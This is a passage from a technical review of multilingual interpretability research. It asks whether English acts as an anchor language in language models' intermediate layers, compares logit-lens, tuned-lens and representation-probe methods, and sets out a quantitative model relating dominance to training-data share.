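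The tuned lens is still useful here despite this objection. A and b are the same for every prompt, so the correction can't supply the right translation for each word. It can only amplify information that the hidden state already contains, such as a sign that the output should be Chinese. If English still leads under the tuned lens, that is stronger evidence than the same result from the logit lens, but if English disappears, we can't tell whether the correction removed a bias or the signal itself.

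The result also depends on the text used to train the lens. Belrose and colleagues had no validation data for BLOOM, so they used text from the Pile, which is overwhelmingly English. Bayazit and colleagues used equal amounts of web text in 27 languages, and *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) trains on Indian languages. A correction learned mainly from English text is rarely trained to predict other languages, so it may push hidden states towards English.

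### The representation probe

Shani and Basirat's probe compares a hidden state with those that ordinary text in each language produces, without using the output matrix. They ran 100 sentences, each available in nine languages, through a model and stored the hidden state of every word at every layer, averaging across tokens when a word had several.

To reduce the number of dimensions at each layer, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and kept enough directions to preserve 98% of the variance. They then modelled each language's hidden states as a Gaussian distribution, a cloud with a centre and a spread in each direction. The nine distributions together form a Gaussian mixture model.

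To classify a hidden state h, the probe calculates how dense each cloud is at that point and divides by the total:

P(L | h) = density of L's cloud at h / sum of all clouds' densities at h

If the densities are 6 for French, 3 for English and 1 for Chinese, the hidden state is 60% French, 30% English and 10% Chinese. A language's dominance is its average percentage over text in the other languages. The formula weights all languages equally, so the probe has no built-in bias toward languages with large shares of the training data.

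The percentages always add up to 100, even for a hidden state that lies far from every cloud. Densities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 give the same percentages as densities of 6, 3 and 1. This is the same problem as the missing 97.4%, and it can be fixed the same way, by reporting the densities along with the percentages. The clouds may also reflect differences in script, tokenization or subject matter. Using translations of the same sentences controls for subject matter, but not for script or tokenization.

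Each cloud consists of hidden states produced by text in one language, so the representation probe is most sensitive to traces of the input language. A hidden state may lie in the French cloud because it retains signs of French input, even though the word it is closest to predicting is English. French would then lead under the probe and English under the logit lens, and both measurements could be correct.

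### Comparing the probes on the same hidden states

Bayazit and colleagues studied how often such disagreements happen across up to 12 models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and up to 27 languages.

The first measurement used first-token scores on 16,146 translation prompts in nine non-English languages. English was strongest in Llama-2, weaker in Aya-23 and weakest in Apertus, where the target language also became strongest in earlier layers. The results also depended on the task. The correct language peaked sharply in the late layers when the model only had to copy a word. When it had to fill a gap in a sentence, the peaks were lower and more languages had competing scores, especially in Llama-2 and Aya-23.

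The three models are ranked by test accuracy, not by share of pretraining data, so their order does not directly show how share relates to dominance. On INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in 44 languages, Llama-2 scored 27.7%, Aya-23 40.1% and Apertus 53.1%. The other two measures of multilingual ability, based on how well a model predicts text in many languages, put Llama-2 slightly ahead of Aya-23, so the order depends on which measure is substituted for share. Aya-23 may have done worse on these two measures because it has had instruction tuning, further training to follow requests, which seems to make models worse at predicting ordinary text. Apertus's instruction-tuned version also did worse than its base version on both.

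The comparison between probes used 882 INCLUDE questions in ten languages, again without English. Because there was no single correct next word, Bayazit and colleagues used either the logit lens or the tuned lens to generate short continuations from the intermediate layers, then ran a language identification tool on them. They applied the representation probe to hidden states at the same positions in the questions.

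The logit lens gave English the most weight. The tuned lens gave more weight to the language of the question, which might be because it measures more accurately or because it is biased towards the final output, as Wendler and colleagues feared. The representation probe also gave the question's language more weight than English, particularly in the third quarter of the layers. The logit lens and the representation probe differed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, where the logit lens showed strong English but the probe gave more weight to the question's language. In Apertus, both methods gave English little weight in the late layers.

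Measuring English's dominance with the logit lens in one model and the representation probe in another could therefore create a false difference between the models or hide a real one. The comparison is only meaningful if both models are measured with the same probe.

### When "dominance" means something else

Bayazit and colleagues use "dominance" for the percentage of whichever language ranks highest in a hidden state. If a hidden state is 70% French and 20% English, dominance is 70% by their definition, while English's dominance as defined here is 20%. Their figure measures how decisive the probe is, so it can be very high even in a model where English plays no part in the intermediate layers.

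Under the representation probe, OLMo-2's top language had a high percentage in almost every layer. Bayazit and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model keeps the languages in separate regions throughout. The high percentage doesn't mean that English dominated, even though OLMo-2's training data is mostly English. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, the top language's percentage dropped sharply in the early layers and recovered later, while in Apertus it stayed low until it rose in the late layers.

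Counting pivots, cases where the top language is not the language of the prompt, helps show which language dominates. Under the representation probe, Llama-2 pivoted to a mixture of English and other languages, and Aya-23 had a temporary surge of pivots to English. Apertus pivoted almost entirely to languages other than English. This would fit the related-language hypothesis if those languages resembled the language of the prompt, but the published pivot rates combine all languages other than English into one category, so they can't be used to check this.

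The shape of each model's curve changed little between subjects such as science and the humanities. Instruction tuning also made little difference, although Bayazit and colleagues had expected it to pull the models towards English.

### Dominance changes during training

Bayazit and colleagues repeated the measurements on OLMo-2 and Apertus, whose developers released intermediate versions, at ten points between about 210 billion and 4 trillion training tokens. In OLMo-2, the top language's percentage under the representation probe was high and stable from the start. Under the logit lens, it settled over roughly the first 20–30% of this period. In Apertus, the results from both probes changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of the way through the period, after which the top language's percentage was around 90% in the late layers.

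These percentages are shares of the training period studied, not of the full training run. For Apertus, 20–40% is roughly 1 to 1.7 trillion tokens, or about 6–11% of its full 15-trillion-token run. The test points were about 420 billion tokens apart, so the change could have been more sudden or more gradual than it looks. The change occurred mainly in the late layers, where the model prepares its output, so it isn't evidence that an anchor language appeared or disappeared.

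Probe results depend on how long a model has trained, as well as on its mixture of languages. Two models with the same share of English could give different readings if one had trained on 200 billion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. This is a concern for experiments that vary the language mixture, since small experimental models often stop training early. The runs by Foroutan and colleagues, for example, ended after 100 to 225 billion tokens, around or before the 200-billion-token point.

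The two kinds of probe rarely gave the same top language at any stage of training, and least often in Apertus. Some of this disagreement may mean little, because when a probe spreads its percentages almost evenly over 21 languages, a tiny difference decides which comes top. Bayazit and colleagues allowed for this when counting pivots during training by including only cases where the top language had at least 60%, but they set no such threshold when measuring agreement. They also cannot determine which kind of probe is right, because nobody knows the true latent language of a hidden state.

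### Checking a probe by changing the hidden state

Another check is to alter the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Qian and Scherrer (2026) did this in *Language Defaults Before Content* with Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer Google model. They chose passages that the model translates well in one direction but badly in another, then copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time.

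In six of the comparisons, the successful prompt asked for English and the other asked for a different language. Copying a hidden state from the successful prompt into the other had little effect before layer 15. At layer 15, it raised the output's similarity to the correct English translation by 8.0 points on a scale of 0 to 100. At layer 16, the gain was 28.5 points, and most outputs switched to English. A hidden state from an unrelated passage worked just as well, so copying at this depth transferred the language but none of the content. Content began to transfer at layer 17. The choice of a specific language other than English began to transfer only at layer 24. The logit lens also showed English in the intermediate layers.

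This is good evidence that the English signal affects what the model does. However, the copied hidden states came from prompts that called for English, so the experiment doesn't show that English is active with other prompts. A closer test of whether English acts as an anchor would remove the English signal during French-to-Chinese translation and measure whether the Chinese answers get worse.

### What a claim about share and dominance must report

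A statement such as "English dominance rises with English share" is hard to interpret without knowing how each point on the curve was produced. The table below lists the minimum details needed for one point, with invented values.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Share | English, 45% of training tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer |
| Training length | 300 billion tokens |
| Task | Translating 120 words from Russian into Arabic |
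| Layers | 17–24 of 32, fixed in advance |
| Candidates | Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian |
| Score | First-token, excluding words that share an opening token between candidates |
| English percentage from uniform noise | 31% |
| Average raw total for all candidates | 0.34 |
| English dominance, logit lens | 62% |
| English dominance, tuned lens | 48% |
| English dominance, representation probe | 21% |
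| Text for fitting the probes | Equal amounts in all five languages |

English would get 31% from a layer that contained no information, so this noise figure is the baseline for the 62%. Each dominance figure also needs a margin of error, because a different set of 120 words would give a slightly different result.

For the claim to hold, the three probes should rank the models in the same order, but they needn't agree on the level of dominance. If English's dominance rises with its share of pretraining data under all three, the output matrix alone is unlikely to explain the trend. If it rises only under the logit lens, longer token vectors or a vocabulary that favors English more could explain it just as well.

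## What each hypothesis predicts

If all three probes show English's dominance rising with its share of the training data, that result fits both the share-tracking and threshold hypotheses, and it doesn't rule out the related-language hypothesis. The papers behind these hypotheses are seldom precise enough to distinguish between them. Wu and colleagues expect the dominant training language to anchor the shared space, but they don't specify how large a lead it needs or whether a larger lead makes it a stronger anchor. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) links dominance to the make-up of the training corpus, but only as speculation. We have to state the hypotheses quantitatively to get predictions that results could contradict.

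### A simple model

The formula below is an illustration. None of the papers discussed here proposes it or fits it to data. It compares two candidate languages, a and b, neither of which is the input or the output:

ln(Dₐ / D_b) = α + β × ln(Sₐ / S_b) + γ × (Rₐ − R_b)

D is a language's dominance, S is its pretraining share, and R is its similarity to the input language on a scale the researcher chooses. Natural logarithms (ln) give a lead and an equal deficit the same size but opposite signs, so a ratio of 2 to 1 becomes 0.69 and 1 to 2 becomes −0.69.

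β measures how strongly dominance responds to share. If the other two terms are zero, the ratio of dominance is the ratio of shares raised to the power β. At β = 1 the two ratios match, so a language with three times the share has three times the dominance. At β = 2 the model exaggerates the leader, and 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. Values between 0 and 1 shrink the lead, just as temperature sampling does (β plays the role of 1/τ), and at β = 0 share has no effect. The share-tracking hypothesis needs β to be clearly above zero but does not commit to a value.

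The intercept, α, is specific to each pair of languages and measures any advantage one has over the other that doesn't come from its share or its similarity to the input. English might have such an advantage because program code uses English keywords, or because the tokenizer splits English words into fewer pieces. With α = 0.5, language a has 1.65 times the dominance of language b when their shares and similarities are equal.

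γ measures the effect of relatedness. If it is positive, the candidate that is more similar to the input gains. Zhong and colleagues state this idea openly, since they conclude that models select the latent language most similar to the source and target. A fuller formula would therefore include similarity to the output as well. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Japanese tokens appeared in layers 20 to 27 during translation from English into Chinese, which suggests a pull towards a relative of the output language. English still had the highest probability, although as the input language it doesn't count as an anchor there.

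### A worked example with Galician

Suppose a model is trained on a corpus that is 60% English, 25% Spanish and 15% other languages, including some Galician and Chinese. It then translates words into Chinese from Galician, a Romance language closely related to Portuguese and Spanish. We'll count only English and Spanish as candidates, set the intercept to zero and ignore relatedness for now.

English has 60/25 = 2.4 times the share of Spanish, which gives these results:

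| β | English-to-Spanish ratio | English dominance | Spanish dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 61% | 39% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 2 | 5.76 | 85% | 15% |

English gets 71% rather than 60% at β = 1 because the percentages cover only the two candidates.

When relatedness is added, Spanish overtakes English if its similarity term (γ times its advantage in similarity over English) exceeds English's existing lead. At β = 1, that lead is ln(2.4), or about 0.88, so a similarity term of 1.5 lowers English to 35% and raises Spanish to 65%. At β = 2, the lead is 1.75, and the same similarity term leaves English ahead with 56%. English can therefore lead on Galician input even in a model where relatedness has a strong effect.

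Portuguese is arguably closer to Galician than Spanish is. If Portuguese made up 5% of this corpus, Spanish would have five times its share, and at β = 1 Portuguese would need a similarity term 1.61 higher than that of Spanish to be equally dominant. The related-language hypothesis specifies a well-represented relative because a close relative with very little training data should be less dominant than a more distant one with a lot.

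### Pulls that come from the probe

Some of the intercept may come from the measurement. For example, the representation probe can weight the languages' clouds differently. Shani and Basirat weighted all languages equally, but *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) describes a version that weights each language by the number of tokens in its sample. If the Hindi sample has twice as many tokens as the English one, this version doubles the odds of Hindi over English for every hidden state. This adds as much as ln(2), or 0.69, to the intercept, regardless of what the model does.

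A probe can also create a false β. When Wu and colleagues estimated which language a token belongs to, they assumed that all languages were equally likely beforehand. They point out that using the real training shares would have made the dominant language look even stronger. For example, if a token is equally common in English and Spanish text, a probe that starts from shares of 60% and 25% will assign it 71% to English and 29% to Spanish. These are the percentages expected if β = 1, but here they result from the shares the researcher gave the probe.

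Shani and Basirat's results appear to include an intercept. In most intermediate layers of BLOOM, Hindi's dominance score was about 0.13, against 0.10 for English, which had a far larger share of the training data. In mGPT, another multilingual model, Hindi reached 0.20 in one layer. Shani and Basirat couldn't explain Hindi's high scores but suggested that its punctuation or inefficient tokenization might contribute.

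### If share has no effect

β may also be close to zero, and the intermediate layers may need no anchor. Shani and Basirat tested the opposite view, that one language dominates. If it did, their probe should have misclassified the other languages' hidden states mainly as that language. Instead, the errors were spread over many languages, with somewhat more going to Hindi.

Their scores give a rough estimate of β. English made up 30% of BLOOM's training corpus and French 12.9%, yet English had a dominance score of about 0.10 in the intermediate layers and French about 0.11. With no intercept or similarity term, β = ln(0.10/0.11) / ln(30/12.9), which is about −0.1. The estimate comes from one pair of languages in one small model. The logit lens, which gave English more weight in the comparison by Bayazit and colleagues, could easily produce a higher intercept or a higher β, so each probe needs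 its own estimate.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) ran controlled training runs that varied the English share of the data from 90% to 20%, and also trained a model without any English. They argue that shared representations are a property of the architecture and don't require a dominant language. But they measured how evenly a model's internal features respond to different languages, not which language the hidden states are nearest to. A shared space could exist at every mixture and still lie closer to English when English has the largest share. They acknowledge that English-dominant models may still align preferentially with English.

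### A threshold as a curve

A real threshold would probably have some width, so an S-curve centred on a share of T can represent it:

D = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−k × (S − T)))

Here k sets the steepness, and S and T are in percentage points. With T = 40 and k = 0.5, dominance has completed 12% of its rise from low to high at a share of 36%, and 88% at a share of 44%. With k = 0.05, the same change is spread over shares from 0% to 80%, which is too gradual to call a threshold.

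The papers cited here only imply this hypothesis. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2025) refers to a language being "sufficiently represented", which suggests a minimum level, but it doesn't propose one. Wu and colleagues divide models into those with and without a dominant language, which could also imply a cut-off, though it may just be a convenient grouping.

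The next table shows what the hypotheses predict for a ratio sweep with two large languages, English and Spanish, assuming no intercept and no difference in similarity. In the threshold columns, a language above the threshold gets 20 times the weight of one below it, which is an arbitrary choice.

| English share | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 8 | Threshold at 50% | Threshold at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
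| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 17% | 5% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 83% | 95% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 95% |

A threshold at 25% would be easy to recognise because English's dominance would jump twice, at about 25% and 75% English, and stay flat in between, where both languages pass the threshold. The curves for β keep rising across that range.

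A threshold at 50% is much harder to distinguish from a smooth curve with β = 8. The two differ by 12 percentage points at shares of 45% and 55%, and by about 5 elsewhere in the table. A sweep at 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% would be unlikely to separate them, given how much the choice of test words or layers can change a dominance score.

Adding a third large language would help distinguish the smooth curve, which depends on a language's lead over the others, from the threshold, which depends on its own share. Suppose the corpus is 40% English, 30% Spanish and 30% Russian, and the input is equally unrelated to all three. On the smooth curve with β = 8, English has (40/30)⁸, or about 10, times the dominance of each of the others, and so 83% of the total. With a threshold at 50%, no language passes and each gets a third.

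### Why two models are not enough

Suppose English has 10% dominance in a model trained on 10% English, and 90% in a model trained on 90% English. A straight line with β = 1 and a single step anywhere between the two points both fit exactly, so these two models can't distinguish a line from a step. Kim and Lee's comparison has a similar limit, because they divide most of their models into a group with under 5% Chinese and a group with about 20%.

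A third run at 30% would distinguish the hypotheses better than one at 50%. It should give 30% if β = 1, 5% if there is a threshold at 50%, and 50% if there is a threshold at 25%. In a run at 50%, English and Spanish are in identical positions if there is no intercept and no difference in similarity, so every hypothesis predicts 50%. Once a jump is known to lie between 10% and 50%, three more runs, each halving the remaining gap, will narrow it to a range of 5 points.

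### Swapping the two languages' shares

Swapping the shares separates their effect from a pull towards English itself. The experimenter trains one model with nine times as much English as Spanish and another with nine times as much Spanish as English, and leaves everything else alone. With an input that is equally similar to both languages, and since ln(9) is about 2.20, the formula gives

Mostly English: ln(D_English / D_Spanish) = α + 2.20β

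Mostly Spanish: ln(D_English / D_Spanish) = α − 2.20β

The share term changes sign and the intercept doesn't. Averaging the two results therefore leaves α, while half their difference is 2.20β.

Suppose English's dominance is 95% in the mostly English model and 20% in the mostly Spanish one. The log ratios are 2.94 and −1.39. Their average gives the intercept, α = 0.78, and their difference gives the slope, β = 0.99. If the intercept were zero, the log ratios would be equal and opposite, and English's dominance in the mostly Spanish model would be 5%. Someone who had only the mostly English model and assumed a zero intercept would calculate β as 2.94/2.20 = 1.34 and conclude that the model exaggerates the leading language's share of the data.

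A run with equal shares can then test the formula. The share term is zero in that run, so an intercept of 0.78 predicts 69% for English. A very different result would mean the formula has the wrong functional form.

A single finished model cannot replace the swap, however many languages it covers. Each language has its own share and may also have its own intercept, so differences in intercepts alone could explain any ranking.

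Both runs have to use the same tokenizer, because a tokenizer trained on each run's own mixture would favour the larger language and add to β. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this by training their tokenizers on equal amounts of all five languages. The tokenizer still often broke Arabic words into small fragments, so equal training data doesn't guarantee an intercept of zero.

In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained models on English and French with nine-to-one splits in both directions. They also trained models on "cloned" languages, copies of English with separate tokens for the same words. Most of these runs had two copies, and some had ten. Because the copies have the same grammar, meaning and tokenization, and are equally similar to any other language, only their share of the training data can systematically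 favour one. A consistent intercept would therefore point to a fault in the probe.

Schäfer and colleagues measured prediction error and the similarity of the two languages' internal representations, but they did not measure dominance. Their English–French corpora also contained no third language to use as input or output in a test for an anchor. A sweep designed for that test would need small, fixed amounts of at least two more languages.

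### Changing the input language

The swap can't isolate the effect of relatedness if the input language never changes. In the Galician example, with β = 1 and a measured English dominance of 35%, the log ratio is −0.62. English's larger share contributes 0.88, so the remaining terms must add up to −1.50, in favour of Spanish. That −1.50 could come entirely from relatedness, or it could combine an intercept of −0.50 with a similarity term of −1.00. As long as the input is Galician and the candidates are English and Spanish, more data can't separate the intercept from the similarity term, because only their sum affects the result.

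Changing the input language of a single trained model solves the problem. Suppose English's dominance rises to 80% when the input is Dutch, which is closer to English than to Spanish. The log ratio is now 1.39, an increase of 2.01. The shares and the intercept haven't changed, so under the formula the whole increase comes from relatedness. LLM-jp, which has equal shares of English and Japanese, switched from one to the other when the output language changed, and this was informative for the same reason. But this kind of experiment can't show how dominance depends on share, because share stays constant.

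Shared spelling can be mistaken for an effect of relatedness. "Libro" means "book" in both Galician and Spanish, so the logit lens may label a hidden state as Spanish when the state only retains the Galician word. Zhong and colleagues suspect that a similar overlap between English and French explains some of the high English readings in Lucie. The test words should therefore be spelled differently in the input language and every candidate language.

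The reverse design holds similarity roughly constant and varies share. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) covers four models and includes two similar languages, German and Dutch. German is well represented in training, while Dutch is a high-resource language in only one of the four models. The study uses both as input languages, but they would also be good candidate anchors. For example, both should be about equally similar to Danish, so a change in their relative dominance on Danish input from one model to another would suggest an effect of share or of some other difference between the models.

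### Results that would count against each hypothesis

Share-tracking and relatedness can both be real, since β and γ can both be positive. They predict different dominant languages only when the language with the most pretraining data is not the input language's closest relative. A threshold can also coexist with relatedness, if similarity to the input determines which of the languages above the threshold dominates.

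| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Share-tracking | In a ratio sweep, dominance stays flat across a wide range of shares |
| Threshold | Dominance rises steadily across the whole sweep, with no jump or flat stretch |
| Related-language | Two candidates have equal shares, and changing the input from a relative of one to a relative of the other leaves their dominance unchanged |

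Testing the related-language hypothesis requires giving the languages equal shares of the pretraining data, because English could otherwise lead on every input by having far more data. Testing the threshold hypothesis requires a sweep of shares that extends well above and below any plausible threshold, since a steady rise between 5% and 20% would not rule out a jump at 40%.

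## Comparing published models with different language shares

The Japanese share of pretraining data in published models ranges from 0.1% in Llama-2 to almost half in LLM-jp-3, so a researcher can compare models with very different shares without training anything. But it is hard to tell how much of the difference between two models comes from their language mix.

### Filling in the blank in four languages

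Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-2 with eight models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. For each language, they tested one continued-pretraining model and one balanced model of similar size. After two completed examples that showed the format, the models had to fill the gap in a short description in their specialised language. One Japanese prompt describes an art of sound that people can hear, and the answer is 音楽 ("music").

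The team built the test from pairs of Japanese and Chinese words with the same meaning but different characters, and had GPT-4 translate them and write the descriptions. This gave 166 sets of matching words. At each layer, they compared the logit lens probability of the whole word in the specialised language with that of its English equivalent.

Llama-2's intermediate layers favoured English for all four languages. In the continued-pretraining models, the specialised language appeared early, but English still dominated in most of these models. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which, similarly, adapted models kept forming their predictions in the original model's language until the final layers. The balanced models relied mainly on their specialised language and used little English.

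The table sets these results against the shares for the models that were trained from scratch and have published figures.

| Model | English | Specialised language | English share ÷ specialised share | Leading language in the intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% | 0.1% Japanese | 897 | English |
| Jais | 59.0% | 29.4% Arabic | 2.01 | Arabic, by implication |
| Lucie | 33.3% | 32.1% French | 1.04 | French, with English sometimes ahead |
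| LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% | 48.6% Japanese | 0.94 | Japanese |

LLM-jp-3's printed shares add up to 101.8%, but the error matters little here. If it is in the figure for other languages, the ratio of 0.94 is right. If it is in the English or the Japanese figure, the true ratio is 0.91 or 0.98, which is still close to even.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* cites the study as a sign that English is probably central because it dominates the pretraining data. The table supports this only roughly. English leads where it has hundreds of times as much data as the other language, but mostly doesn't where the two have similar amounts.

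Jais is the most interesting row because English has twice Arabic's share, so English should lead if dominance simply followed share. Zhong and colleagues write that the balanced models rely mainly on their specialised language and name Lucie as the only outlier, which implies that Arabic led in Jais. But they give no separate figures for Jais in their discussion, and they mention elsewhere that Arabic answers had low probabilities in the Arabic-specialised models. They suspect that GPT-4's translations were the cause, because they couldn't check whether it had chosen the usual Arabic words. If GPT-4 picked a rare synonym, the measurement would miss the probability a model gave to the common word. The size of any Arabic lead in Jais is therefore uncertain.

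### The answer is also in the specialised language

Even a clear Arabic lead in Jais would not refute the share-tracking hypothesis, because the prompt and answer are both in Arabic. The Arabic word may become probable in the intermediate layers only because the model is about to produce it. This test can therefore identify English as an anchor but not the language a model specialises in.

The task can have a large effect, which *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* tested across 54 translation tasks in three models. Using a language as the output significantly changed the measured probabilities for 12 of 13 languages, and using it as the input did so for 7.

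Suppose a language's dominance is proportional to its share, but is multiplied by some factor when the prompt and answer are in that language. In Llama-2, English has about 560 times the share of French and still leads on French prompts, so the factor must be below 560. If Arabic leads on Arabic prompts in Jais, the factor must be above 2. Any value in between would fit both results, so the test barely constrains the hypothesis that dominance tracks share.

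Zhong and colleagues had already avoided this problem in 2024. They gave fill-in-the-blank prompts in French and Chinese to Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp, all with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, and measured the probabilities of the English and Japanese words, although neither language was the input or the output. In Llama-2, the Japanese words had almost no probability. In Swallow, both languages appeared, with English ahead. In LLM-jp, the lead switched between them, as described earlier.

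Swallow's English lead fits its lifetime share of Japanese, which is below 10%, better than its 90% share in the final stage of training.

The three models also fit the prediction that dominance follows data share, since those with more Japanese in their lifetime training have more Japanese in their intermediate layers. But their vocabulary sizes follow the same order, with Swallow's 43,176 entries in the middle. The whole-word score is biased against words split into many pieces, so the differences in vocabulary size could produce the same ranking.

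### English words that are also French

Lucie's English readings may have a more mundane cause. Zhong and colleagues made sure the English and French answers in each set were different words, but some of the English answers are also French words with a similar meaning. If the French answer is "avis" and the English answer is "opinion", for example, a French speaker could use either word. The test would count the probability of "opinion" as English even if the model was about to output it as a French word.

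Wendler and colleagues' rule against shared opening tokens would catch pairs such as "principe" and "principle", but it would miss "avis" and "opinion", which start differently. Because "opinion" is also a French word, a French test would also need to exclude every English answer that appears in a French dictionary.

Without that check, Lucie provides little evidence about what happens when two languages have equal shares. The overlap raises English's score, the French prompts and answers raise French's, and nobody has measured either effect.

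### What Kim and Lee's match rate measures

Kim and Lee used a vocabulary-based measure called Match@Peak. In their main result, it averaged 16.43% for Chinese in three models with about 20% Chinese training data, compared with 3.90% in two English-centric models with less than 5%. They interpret the fourfold difference as an effect of the training mix on the model's internal geometry.

To compute the measure, Kim and Lee ran sentences in English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese through each model. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the language from the hidden state of the last token. The classifier learns one direction in hidden-state space for each language. They then assigned each token in the vocabulary to the direction closest to its vector in the output matrix, and found the layer where the most tokens were assigned to the Chinese direction. The score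 is the percentage of those tokens that were in Chinese characters, so 16.43% means about one in six.

This result describes how language directions relate to the vocabulary. It doesn't measure anchoring, because it doesn't show which language dominates when a model translates Russian into Arabic. The depth of the peak also ranges from 13% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B to 81% of the way through Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

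A bigger problem is the missing baseline. If the Chinese direction attracted tokens at random, the match rate would equal the percentage of Chinese tokens in the vocabulary. Kim and Lee's figures for individual models give a lower limit for that percentage. In OpenR1-7B, the Chinese direction attracted 67.4% of the vocabulary, and 15.9% of those tokens were Chinese:

0.674 × 0.159 = 10.7%

At least 10.7% of that vocabulary is therefore Chinese, so random assignment would also score at least 10.7%. The same calculation for OpenMath2-8B, an English-centric model, gives a minimum of 2.0%. If its vocabulary contains far fewer Chinese tokens, as seems likely, differences between the tokenizers could explain much of the fourfold gap.

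A comparison of Qwen2.5-7B and OpenR1-7B, which use the same tokenizer, also suggests that the match rate mostly reflects the vocabulary. The Chinese direction attracted only 23.1% of the tokens in Qwen2.5-7B, about a third of its share in OpenR1-7B. If the direction selected mainly Chinese tokens, this smaller group should have had a much higher match rate, but its rate was 17.7%, barely higher than the 15.9% in OpenR1-7B.

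The results for the other languages add little. French scored 0.85% in the English-centric models and 0.80% in the Chinese-inclusive ones, but Kim and Lee identified French, Spanish and German tokens by their accented letters, which most words in these languages lack.

### Five models from two families

The five models Kim and Lee compare come from two families, Qwen and Llama, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. The three Chinese-inclusive models are Qwen2.5-7B, a mathematical version of it, and OpenR1-7B, which other developers built from the mathematical version. The two English-centric models are Llama-3.1-8B and OpenMath2-8B, which is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on mathematics. The models in each family share a tokenizer and an original training mix.

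If share had no effect and the five models were independent, the three Chinese-inclusive models would all outscore the other two by chance 1 time in 10. With only two families to compare, the Chinese-inclusive family would score higher by chance half the time, so the result is less surprising.

The sixth model, GPT-OSS-20B, comes from a different developer. Kim and Lee call it a balanced baseline, and it scored 6.0% for Chinese, between the two groups. They don't give its language shares, so we can't place it on a curve. *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also analyzes six models in the same five languages, but its abstract doesn't mention the contrast between the groups.

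Significance tests can hide how few training mixes a study compares. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* found that language probabilities in Aya-23 and Llama-3.1 differed significantly for 8 of 13 languages, even after correcting for the number of tests. However, the 54 translation tasks are repeated measurements of the same two models. They can establish that the models differ, but they provide only one comparison between training mixes, and Aya-23's mix is not public.

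### A probe that found little sign of a dominant language

Shani and Basirat used their representation probe to look for a dominant language in mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and a version of BLOOM (1.7 billion). English and Russian are prominent in mGPT's pretraining data, and English has the largest share of BLOOM's.

They concluded that the evidence for a dominant language was weak. Dominance scores in the intermediate layers were mostly around 0.10, close to the 0.11 that an even split among nine languages would give. The probe's top choices are more informative. The table below averages their published error rates over the eight other languages to show how often the probe placed another language's words in the English, French or Hindi region.

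| Region | mGPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 2% |
| French | 11% | 15% |
| Hindi | 23% | 25% |

English showed almost no dominance in the intermediate layers of either model. This is the best evidence so far that a 30% share of pretraining data doesn't make English dominant there, at least under this probe and in a small model.

The table also shows a stronger pull towards Hindi and French than Shani and Basirat's summary suggests. Oddly, the same two languages attract most of the errors in two models with different training data. This may be because their clouds are broader than the others, and a broad cloud picks up hidden states that lie far from every centre. The errors would then reflect the shape of the clouds more than any language's role in the model.

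Czech and Icelandic provide weak evidence that a language's share of the training data has an effect. Neither language was in the training data of either model, and their scores in the intermediate layers were slightly lower, between 0.05 and 0.09. But this only compares languages with no data to languages with some.

Shani and Basirat also examined the words that fell most clearly in another language's region. Most were punctuation marks and names. Most of the English and French nouns among them were related or borrowed words, such as "club", so shared spelling probably accounts for many of these cases.

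### Larger models stay closer to the input language

Differences in model size can also be mistaken for effects of language share. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and three of Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion). The models answered multiple-choice questions from three multilingual tests, one of which covers 122 languages. At every fourth layer, the researchers used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the answers in the question's language with those of their English translations.

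In the two smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen, English led in the middle layers. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the question's language led from layer 22 onwards, and the two larger Qwen models showed a similar trend. Anyone comparing a small English-heavy model with a large multilingual one could easily mistake this difference between model sizes for an effect of the training mix.

Zhong and colleagues matched model sizes within each language, but their Japanese and Chinese models have 13 billion parameters while their French and Arabic ones have about 7 billion. Size, as well as shared words, could therefore help explain why English sometimes leads in Lucie.

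The finding on size may reflect how the prompts were written. They listed the answer options in the question's language, so a model could copy them, and larger models may be better at copying. Steering experiments by Lim and colleagues suggest that copying is not the whole explanation. Pushing the hidden states towards English improved accuracy more in the smaller models, as we would expect if those models relied more on English. But Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models had less room to improve.

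The second reason is that English led in the intermediate layers of Llama-2 at all three sizes, including 70 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't remove that lead when almost 90% of the training data is English. Perhaps a larger model can keep more languages separate only if it was trained on enough text in each. If so, size and share interact, and a comparison has to vary both.

### Tokenizers, data quality and model generations

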